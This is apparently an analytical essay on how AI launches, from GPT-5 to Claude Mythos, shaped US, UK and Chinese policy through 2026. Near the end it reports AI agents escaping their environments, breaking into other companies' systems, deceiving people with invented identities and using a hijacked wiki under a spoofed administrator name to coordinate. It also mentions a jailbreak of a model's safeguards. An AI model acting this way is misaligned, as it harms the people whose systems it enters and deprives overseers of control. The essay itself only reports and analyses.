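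GPT-5's test results were good. It raised the best ECI score by 2.5 points in two months and was almost exactly on the trend for reasoning models. Epoch AI drew that trend line in hindsight, using data that included GPT-5 and later models, so the close fit is less impressive. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 came first on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks but scored below xAI's Grok 4 on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* judged it about as good as o3, which was less than four months old.

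Users could honestly disagree about GPT-5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always completed about a third, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Two days after GPT-5's launch, Sacks wrote on social media that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the whole post. Sacks said pessimists had predicted a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave all others behind. Instead, he wrote, the top models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming specialised. He did not name GPT-5. He acknowledged strong improvement and wrote that the situation could change.

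Sacks was right that the leaders were close together. GPT-5 was about 3 points ahead of Grok 4 on the ECI and 6 ahead of Anthropic's best model, or roughly three to five months of progress at the pace of the time. But the gap between companies is weak evidence of how fast they are all improving, and the best score was rising more than twice as fast as before reasoning models. His evidence counts mostly against a sudden takeoff by a single company. People who expected a gradual takeoff had predicted roughly what he described, and some of them hoped that steady progress would persuade governments to prepare, whereas Sacks took it as a reason for calm.

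Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". One launch could hardly prove that, especially one that was in line with the trend. Mowshowitz quotes a Washington policy adviser whose acquaintances, many of whom barely used AI, kept asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". This is an anecdote, but it fits what the two officials said publicly.

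The disappointment with GPT-5 probably changed the arguments more than the policy. Mowshowitz, who feared that it would mislead the government, also noted that the administration had been focusing on market share for months. It had made a deal to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates in May, well before GPT-5. In September, Krishnan told Axios (*How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025) that the race was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. In California, Newsom still signed SB 53 less than eight weeks after the launch. Federal officials held to their view until the following spring when, according to Platformer, they changed their minds because of Claude Mythos.

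### How a launch can lower perceived progress

In the threshold example at the start, people always underestimated AI, so a launch could only raise their estimate. But advertising can also push the estimate too high. Suppose capability is at 100 units, and months of promises have led people to expect a model at 115. The company then releases one at 103. Capability has risen by 3 units, but people lower their estimate by 12, and some will conclude that progress has stopped.

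The name GPT-5 helped create expectations of a much larger model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3, while GPT-5 probably took only about three times as much as GPT-4. Transformer argues that OpenAI had taught people to expect a big increase in size with each new number, then used the next number for a refinement. If OpenAI had called o3 GPT-5, the public could have tried the same technology in April under a more fitting name, with no change in how capabilities improved over time.

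Frequent releases also made the improvement hard to see. GPT-5 scored almost 24 points higher than GPT-4, more than three times GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. But nine other models had set new records in the 29 months between the two, so only about a tenth of the gain came with GPT-5's launch. People who compared GPT-5 with o3 saw a small improvement, while those who had last tried AI in 2023 would have seen a much larger one if they had used the right version.

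Many people who tried GPT-5 got quick answers without extended reasoning. GPT-5 was several models under one name, and an automatic router chose which one answered. OpenAI admitted that the router had failed on the first day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Altman wrote that the share of free users using a reasoning model on a given day rose from less than 1% to 7% after the launch. Later scores indicate how much weaker a quick version can be. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick version, scored 143.6, a gap equal to about a year of progress.

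A better model makes little difference for many everyday requests because, as Mowshowitz notes, fast models often already answer simple questions correctly. He also cites Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who explained that progress looks slowest to people who compare quick, cheap models and fastest to those who compare the most expensive ones. Companies have reason to give free users the cheap models, so free access, which helped ChatGPT spread in 2022, can leave the public with an outdated idea of what the best models can do.

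### Visibility, rivalry and expectation

Low visibility largely explains the quiet reception of o1. It cannot explain the reception of GPT-5, because about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week by then, far more than had ever used R1. Visibility made the reaction larger, but how impressed people were depended on what they had expected.

The effect of rivalry is harder to isolate, because R1 differed from o1 in its price, openness and visible reasoning as well as its country of origin. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which Google updated on January 21, 2025, one day after R1's release, offers a rough comparison. People could also try this reasoning model for free and read its reasoning. It scored 136.2 on the ECI, 3.5 points below R1, and politicians ignored it. The lower score and an interface meant for developers account for some of the difference in reaction. But even if the scores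 had been reversed, Google's model would not have led a senator to propose cutting off research with China, as R1 did.

Chinese competition attracted attention only while it was a surprise. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an improved R1, which was also free and open. It scored 2 points higher than the first version, but the stock market didn't crash and there was no new talk of a Sputnik moment. The new R1 was further behind the best American models than the original had been, but people also already knew that Chinese companies could build reasoning models.

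R1 and GPT-5 got strong reactions because each contradicted a widespread belief. Many people thought heavy spending had given American companies a safe lead, so when R1 contradicted this, they talked about China and chips. GPT-5 led to a discussion of hype because people had expected the next major version to bring another leap. Neither belief had much to do with whether AI was becoming dangerous, and neither launch produced safety rules. o1 gave much better evidence on that question, but few people outside the field had expectations about reasoning models that it could contradict.

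This is a problem for Altman's 2023 Senate argument that releasing models step by step gives institutions time to adjust. That argument depends on people adding up the steps, as the threshold example did. People who compare each new model only with the one before may see a long series of small improvements and never react to the total.

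## 2026: Claude Mythos and the change of course in Washington

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would have left American companies largely free to build and release what they liked. By July, the administration had asked developers to let it examine their strongest models before release, and had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just launched. As GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) recounts, the change began when Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview, eighteen days after the framework came out.

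### A leak and a limited release

The public first heard of the model through a leak, when *Fortune* reported at the end of March that Anthropic was developing a powerful new family of models, according to *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released* (Forrest, 2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. It did not plan to make the model generally available, because it believed the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

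Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company instead gave access to eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. More than 40 others that build or maintain such software also got access, and Anthropic offered all the participants up to $100 million worth of free use. It reported that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

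Anthropic expected other developers to match these abilities soon, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. The independent software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* the same day that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison, 2026).

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready* (Bailey, 2026) argues that the designation partly explains why Mythos caught the administration off guard, since a developer can't easily give officials a clear picture of what is coming once they have labelled it a threat. Anthropic still briefed senior officials across the government before the announcement, according to The Hill's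 *Anthropic’s Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026).

### Officials who had not used the model

Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss the danger to the banking system. Other governments followed within a week. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* reports that the governor of the Bank of England named Mythos as a risk in a speech on April 15, and that the Bank arranged an emergency briefing for the heads of Britain's eight largest banks. Finance ministers and central bankers in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had far more questions about Mythos than answers, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026).

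By April 16, officials were also negotiating to use the model inside the government while the Pentagon was still trying to blacklist its developer, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The next day Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that the two officials were interested both because criminals might use Mythos or a similar tool to break into the financial system and because agencies with early access could find the weaknesses first.

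In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in Paris. In April 2026, after a White House briefing, he held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. He warned that new models such as Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments were not equipped to cope. "We all need to work together on this," he told them, according to a newspaper report that Sarkari Forms reposted.

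Few of the people in these discussions could have tried the model. In late April, even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian government computers, had no access. By early May, however, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, according to Platformer.

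Unlike with ChatGPT, the public could only read about Mythos. Senior officials heard about it from the developer and responded in days, rather than the months they took after ChatGPT's release.

The announcement met Birkland's criteria about harm much better than ChatGPT's launch had, because Mythos suggested one obvious danger to institutions that already had regulators. A treasury secretary could call bankers about a threat to their computers without having a view on the future of AI.

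### A proposal that lasted two days

The first restriction came around the end of April, when the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to the model from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials feared that the model would reach people who would misuse it, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both that many customers and the government. Anthropic denied that it lacked the computing power.

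No law gave the White House the power to enforce its request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it, but that doing so would have damaged an already poor relationship with the White House. The newsletter quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

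Officials were already drafting something more formal, and in late April they discussed possible guidance with companies. One source told Axios that the effort was a way to "save face and bring em back in" (*White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*, 2026). The new policy was partly a way to work with Anthropic again despite the Pentagon's designation.

On May 5, Politico reported that a 16-page draft order in circulation would set up a system for reviewing the most capable models before release. The same day, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models that might create vulnerabilities should be released only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug".

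Wiles contradicted him that evening. She said the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and would rely on innovators rather than bureaucracy. By Bailey's count, this retreat came 48 hours after the idea was first reported, but Wiles had retreated only from compulsory approval. The three companies' testing agreements remained in place, and work on the order continued.

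Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, and the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to watch. He called off the signing after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Twelve days later, he signed a nearly identical order.

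### The executive order of June 2

The text, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can carry out and defend against cyberattacks, and to set the score above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. By the same deadline, the agencies had to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners.

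Trump also told agencies to strengthen their own systems and to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The order expressly rules out using its section on new models to create a mandatory licence.

The May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access instead of 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The White House also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials whom the agencies must consult. This addition reflected a fight between the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies over who should supervise new models, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*.

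In January 2025 Trump had revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report the results of their safety tests. The new order is voluntary, but it goes further in one respect: it lets the government examine the model itself before anyone outside the company relies on it. It also selects models by measured ability, whereas Biden's order selected them by the computing power used in training. This addresses one of Governor Newsom's objections to SB 1047, that a small model might be as dangerous as a large one.

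In another respect the new order is much narrower. Its drafters were reacting to a model whose hacking abilities had frightened them, and they based the threshold only on cyber abilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered, although Biden's order had singled out that danger.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before deployment, though this slightly undervalues the agreements of early May. Senator Bernie Sanders thought a voluntary scheme did "almost nothing to protect Americans". But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntary character a fiction and expected officials to use such open-ended orders to extend their control over AI.

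As in 2023, most of the ideas predated the alarm. Bailey notes that pre-release evaluations and information sharing had begun to take shape at the safety institute under Biden's order. Anthropic was also an active policy entrepreneur. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the June order. The order's two stages, first government and then trusted partners, resemble Anthropic's release of Mythos.

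### Withdrawal and return

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including separate AI programs that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. The department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented.

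The department acted after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of the companies in Project Glasswing. The researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and make it identify some software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

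In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that no developer can prevent every jailbreak and that requiring this would stop the release of new models across the industry. It later reported that several weaker models it tested, some from other companies, could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, Anthropic said every model it tried could do the same. Anthropic is an interested party, but if its account is right, officials were responding to a safeguard failure that exposed nothing new, and they probably would have ignored a similar report about an ordinary model.

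Two days before the directive, Amodei had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. Anthropic complained that this use of power was neither transparent nor based on technical facts. Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, thought the company had brought the directive on itself through "ridiculous fear mongering". Ball called the directive "baffling" because the administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China while cutting off allies who were using Mythos to protect their systems.

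On June 26 the department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

In return, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refused more harmless requests. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce and notes that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, could not risk the government turning its models off. In *The Mythos Moment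 and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) says he thinks the department strong-armed the company and that an "ad hoc licensing regime" had replaced the freedom to train, test and release.

Within ten days of disclaiming any licensing requirement, the government had stopped a model by other means. The June order did not authorise the directive, but the department could issue it without that authorisation.

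### What officials had believed

Ball, who co-wrote the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, gave the best-known explanation for the change of course. He told The Hill on April 13 that "a bunch of people" in the administration were coming to realise that AI had not plateaued, contrary to what some officials had predicted the previous summer. "The administration was not prepared to deal with this," he said.

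The public record supports Ball's account. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had both taken the disappointing reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 as a sign that warnings of very powerful AI were wrong. But Ball was reporting on other people's thoughts, and he couldn't say how many had changed their minds or whether a briefing, a colleague or a worried banker had persuaded them.

He also soon had a commercial interest. In June he announced that he was joining OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to work on its policy, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). By then he was criticising the government's response more than its earlier complacency. 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026) summarises a podcast in which he said that about 15 people were improvising the rules for AI, in a repeat of the regulatory panic of 2023. His April remarks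 deserve more weight because he made them before the new job was public and they flattered nobody.

### How far ahead of the trend was Mythos?

If Ball is right, officials were reacting to progress they could have noticed earlier. But Mythos might have been a real leap in capability, which would have surprised even well-informed officials. Which account is correct depends on which abilities are measured.

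The clearest evidence of a leap comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a version of its capabilities index and drew a straight line through the scores of models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same spring, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

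The existence of two versions of Mythos Preview confused the early debate. Some testers had received an unfinished version that was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Alexander Barry pointed out in an online discussion that several of the less impressive results people quoted, including METR's, came from the unfinished version. Both companies' models also scored near the maximum on many older benchmarks, so those tests couldn't separate them.

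Both of Epoch AI's intervals exclude zero, so Mythos and GPT-5.5 were probably both ahead of trend. But the trend line covers little more than a year, and nobody would have singled out cybersecurity if Mythos hadn't become famous for it. Even a model that is ordinary on average will be ahead of trend at something. However, Anthropic had named cybersecurity on the first day, so Epoch AI was checking a specific claim rather than searching for one that happened to hold.

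METR estimated the unfinished version's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but it warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, at 14 hours. If the horizon had kept growing at its recent pace, it would have reached roughly 20 hours by April. Todd guessed around 40 hours for Mythos, based on Anthropic's internal scores. Both 20 and 40 hours fall within METR's interval, so its estimate doesn't show whether Mythos followed the trend or jumped ahead of it.

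Mythos looks much more ordinary on general ability. Epoch AI had not published a score when Todd wrote, but outsiders converted Anthropic's internal results to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161. Todd had heard that this was slightly too high. The trend line for reasoning models was at about 159 in early April, and a score of 161 would be less than two months ahead of it.

Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in the two months since Opus 4.6. The company probably includes more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI does, but Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of the differences. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic had been behind its rivals on Epoch AI's index, so a large improvement over its own earlier models could be a small advance for the industry.

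| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | 7 months ahead of trend (3–13) | 3 months ahead (1–5) |
| METR's 50% time horizon | at least 16 hours (8.5–55), unfinished version | no figure published by May 2026 |
| General ECI score | about 161, an outside estimate | 158.7 |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | about 6 months of progress in 2 | – |

Todd thought the result could be a fluke, or Anthropic might simply have caught up. The company might also have trained an unusually large model, which would be consistent with Mythos costing about five times as much to use as its predecessor. It could not repeat such an increase every few months. Another possibility was that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. The company's staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Todd cited a more sceptical estimate of 1.6 times,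 which would speed up overall progress by only about 20%. He thought a fluke or a larger model was most likely.

The cause of this step matters for the idea of a gradual takeoff. A single expensive model would produce one early step, after which progress would return to the earlier trend. If AI research had begun to accelerate itself, more steps would follow at shorter intervals, and governments would have less time to respond to each.

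### The sceptics' case

Some people in computer security thought the danger was exaggerated, including the lead developer of curl, a free program that transfers data and runs on billions of devices. He was promised access to Mythos, but after waiting for weeks he accepted someone else's offer to run the model on curl's code and send him the results.

His account, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), describes a report that listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Curl's security team examined them for several hours and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs clearly and with hardly any mistakes. He concluded that "the big hype around this model so far was primarily marketing."

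Curl was a hard test, however. Several other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in less than a year, so Mythos could find only what those tools and many human experts had missed. The result is good evidence that earlier AI was already strong at finding flaws, but little evidence of how Mythos would perform on neglected code. The developer admitted that a test on one program proves little, and he had no doubt that modern AI tools in general were far better than the older kind.

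Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Spending is another reason to doubt that this increase came from a much better model. Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and OpenAI was paying for a similar effort. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on it. AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used as examples.

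Epoch AI answered by distinguishing between finding a weakness and exploiting it. Mythos was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses. In one of the British AI Security Institute's simulated networks, it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever succeeded. It remained unclear how much better Mythos was at finding weaknesses for the same money. Its main advantages there seemed to be that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered, which saved experts a lot of time.

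The sceptics therefore had a good case against Anthropic's most dramatic evidence, the thousands of newly discovered flaws, but a weaker one against the officials' main fear. Attackers have to exploit flaws as well as find them, and Mythos had improved most at exploiting them.

### The quieter reception of GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 is the closest comparison to Mythos. OpenAI released it to the public in the same season. It was nearly as good as Mythos on general tests and matched the unfinished version of Mythos on many cyber benchmarks. OpenAI restricted only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for people who defend important systems.

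Officials did not treat GPT-5.5 as a separate emergency. It probably strengthened the case for the June order, since OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed congressional staff on cyber threats, and Bailey and Mowshowitz each discuss the two companies' models together. But people called the episode the "Mythos moment", and the directive of June 12 applied only to Anthropic, which argued that GPT-5.5 could have done everything described in Amazon's report.

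The April version of Mythos was better at exploiting flaws than GPT-5.5, which explains part of the difference. Officials also had less reason to be surprised by GPT-5.5, because Mythos had already changed their view by the time they considered it. Nobody could point to a disaster after GPT-5.5's release, and some people took this as evidence that the fear of Mythos had been excessive.

Because OpenAI did not go first, the comparison can't show how Washington would have reacted to a public release of a similarly capable model without warning.

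### A leap, a backlog or a decision to withhold

A reaction as strong as April's probably required a real leap in ability, but the leap can't explain how strong it was. Seven months is a large lead, but o1 had also raised the general trend, and politicians barely noticed. Unlike o1, Mythos had abilities that mattered to people responsible for banks and power grids, and it may have crossed the threshold from occasionally producing a working attack to often producing one.

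A little over half of officials' surprise at Mythos may have come from the backlog of unnoticed progress rather than from the leap. This rough estimate assumes that they had an accurate idea of AI's cyber abilities when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then stopped revising it because they thought progress was over. By April 7 they would have missed eight months of normal improvement, and Mythos was another seven months ahead of the trend. With Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months for the leap, the backlog's share ranges from 38% to 73%. Mythos is therefore a mixed case, whereas in the threshold example from the start, the whole correction came from steady growth.

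The effect of Anthropic's decision to withhold the model is harder to quantify. A company that refuses to sell its best product gives people a reason to believe its warning, even if the refusal is also good publicity. But OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for similar reasons in 2019, and no government made rules in response. The difference in 2026 was that Anthropic could point to flaws that other organisations had confirmed and repaired, while OpenAI had been able to describe only possible misuse. Companies such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks also publicly supported the project after weeks of using the model.

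Withholding Mythos also gave officials something to decide. If Anthropic had put it on sale, agencies could have bought it like anyone else. Instead there was a list of approved users. The Treasury wanted to be on it, the White House wanted to limit it, and the June order gave the government a say in choosing the next list. The decision to withhold thus explains much of the form that policy took. The trigger therefore depended on one company's judgement, and a competitor with a similar model could have chosen differently.

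Officials were also under pressure from voters, who were increasingly hostile to data centres and worried about their jobs. The Information also blames staff turnover and turf battles for the collapse of the administration's hands-off policy. These problems had already been building for months when the White House published its deregulatory framework on March 20. They made it easier for officials to change course, but they don't explain why the change began in the second week of April.

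If Mythos had been a smaller leap, Washington might still have changed course, only later. At the pace of Epoch AI's earlier trend, the best models would have reached Mythos's cyber abilities around November 2026. By then, officials who still believed in a plateau would have missed fifteen months of ordinary progress.

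## After Mythos: whether launches will keep prompting governments to act

The June order's deadlines for testing and early access passed at the start of August, but little about the arrangement was public by December. Several of the most striking political statements on AI that autumn followed incidents and private briefings rather than launches.

### The voluntary framework in practice

GPT-5.6 is the clearest public example of a launch prompting government action since the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. OpenAI limited its release at first because the government asked it to. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Developers can refuse such requests, but they have just seen how an export control directive from the Commerce Department can affect a company's products.

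The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help attackers and would soon stop working as a test. But if officials also withhold which models they have examined and why they delayed any of them, outsiders can't tell whether they treat rival companies alike.

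The framework also means that intelligence officials may examine a new model before even selected companies do, which should make officials harder to surprise. Their early access doesn't create common knowledge, though, because a legislator who wants a hearing can't point colleagues to a classified test result.

### Incidents without a launch

From late July, accidents took over part of the role that launches had played. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe the events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay for the book's first anniversary. AI agents at OpenAI began escaping their confines in May, were active on the public internet in June, and in July broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August it emerged that the events had been much worse than the first announcements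 implied.

In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents got out of closed environments. In one, agents being tested by the British AI Security Institute manipulated people using invented human identities. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. They made some edits under a copy of an administrator's name, with one Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki months before the public did.

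These incidents met Birkland's criteria better than any launch had, since they were sudden and rare, and the break-ins harmed identifiable companies. But they didn't meet his criterion that policymakers and the public learn of an event at nearly the same time, because the developer knew first and chose when to tell everyone else.

The industry reacted quickly. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. She thinks the incidents and an apparent acceleration in progress together led to the wider calls to slow AI development. Dario Amodei's proposal to "pace the frontier" won rare agreement from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, though *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, calls the phrase "incredibly hollow".

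On September 30, a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley held a hearing on "Rogue AI". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), given on behalf of METR, discussed the Hugging Face break-in. Unlike the Senate hearing that followed o1's launch, this one was about a recent event, but there was still no comprehensive federal AI law at the end of the year.

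Americans were receptive to such warnings. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though that figure combines mild unease with real fear. Neither poll shows how much the summer's incidents added to public concern. Pew's June survey can't show this either, because it was conducted before OpenAI had disclosed anything.

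### London and Beijing in November

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". Under it, people would be able to tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve good purposes such as medicine. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

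He was worried that AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He named no product, and said his warning came from conversations over the previous few days with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

The institute's leaders had sent Burnham their own warning in a letter dated November 29, saying that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They relied partly on figures the companies had disclosed. OpenAI, for example, valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

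The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports Burnham saying that AI had apparently helped someone attack the work and pensions ministry's computers the week before. The disclosures about self-improving AI led him to make a diplomatic proposal, but he took his most concrete domestic steps in response to the attack: an investigation, a review of every department's defences and an amendment to an existing cybersecurity bill.

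New models came out so often in 2026 that almost any date fell shortly after a launch, so timing can't show whether one of them prompted Burnham's warning. His own account is better evidence, and it resembles what happened in May 2023, when Rishi Sunak changed course after meeting company heads. This time a government institute was also there to brief Burnham. Sunak had founded it amid the attention that followed ChatGPT's launch in 2022, so that launch may have had a small, late influence on Burnham's warning.

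China's warning came two weeks earlier. On November 16 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published 青原's (Qing Yuan's) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might threaten human survival.

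The essay mentions no launches. It cites faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, flaws in open models that hurt companies in dozens of countries, and a speech Xi Jinping gave in July. Much of it is about other matters, such as poor countries' lack of computing power and the export controls of "certain countries". It proposes more cooperation and monitoring, with AI always under human control, but no slowdown.

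jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, quotes the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The same post cautions that it may be only the journal's view, and that some Chinese readers take the key phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

The idea had been building in official media all year:

- In January, the *People's Daily* ran a conversation on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, 彭 and 曾's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026).
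- In September, China issued a third version of its AI safety framework, which named loss of control as a risk. The governance specialist Nicolas Miailhe praised it in an interview, 张's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026).
- The same month, state media carried warnings from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, as Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, shows in translation.

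Beijing was still dismissing American warnings as "fearmongering" in mid-September, according to the column in The Straits Times, so the *Qiushi* essay took a new, harsher tone on a familiar subject. The diplomatic calendar most likely explains the essay's timing. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days later, and Trump then said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Governments had also timed their announcements around a summit in 2023.

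### Why triggers might recur

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written just before the June directive, Amodei attributes earlier failures to how people judged AI. Those who extrapolated from its progress expected it to matter as much as nuclear weapons, while those who looked at the products of the day saw something like a new consumer app. He thinks little more than transparency laws was possible until AI's effects became visible. He writes that Mythos made the evidence "undeniable", and he expects biological dangers and then dangers from autonomous AI to do the same. He sees a "window of opportunity" in the combination of clear risks, early economic disruption and a public backlash, but worries that the first policies are already at least a year behind the technology.

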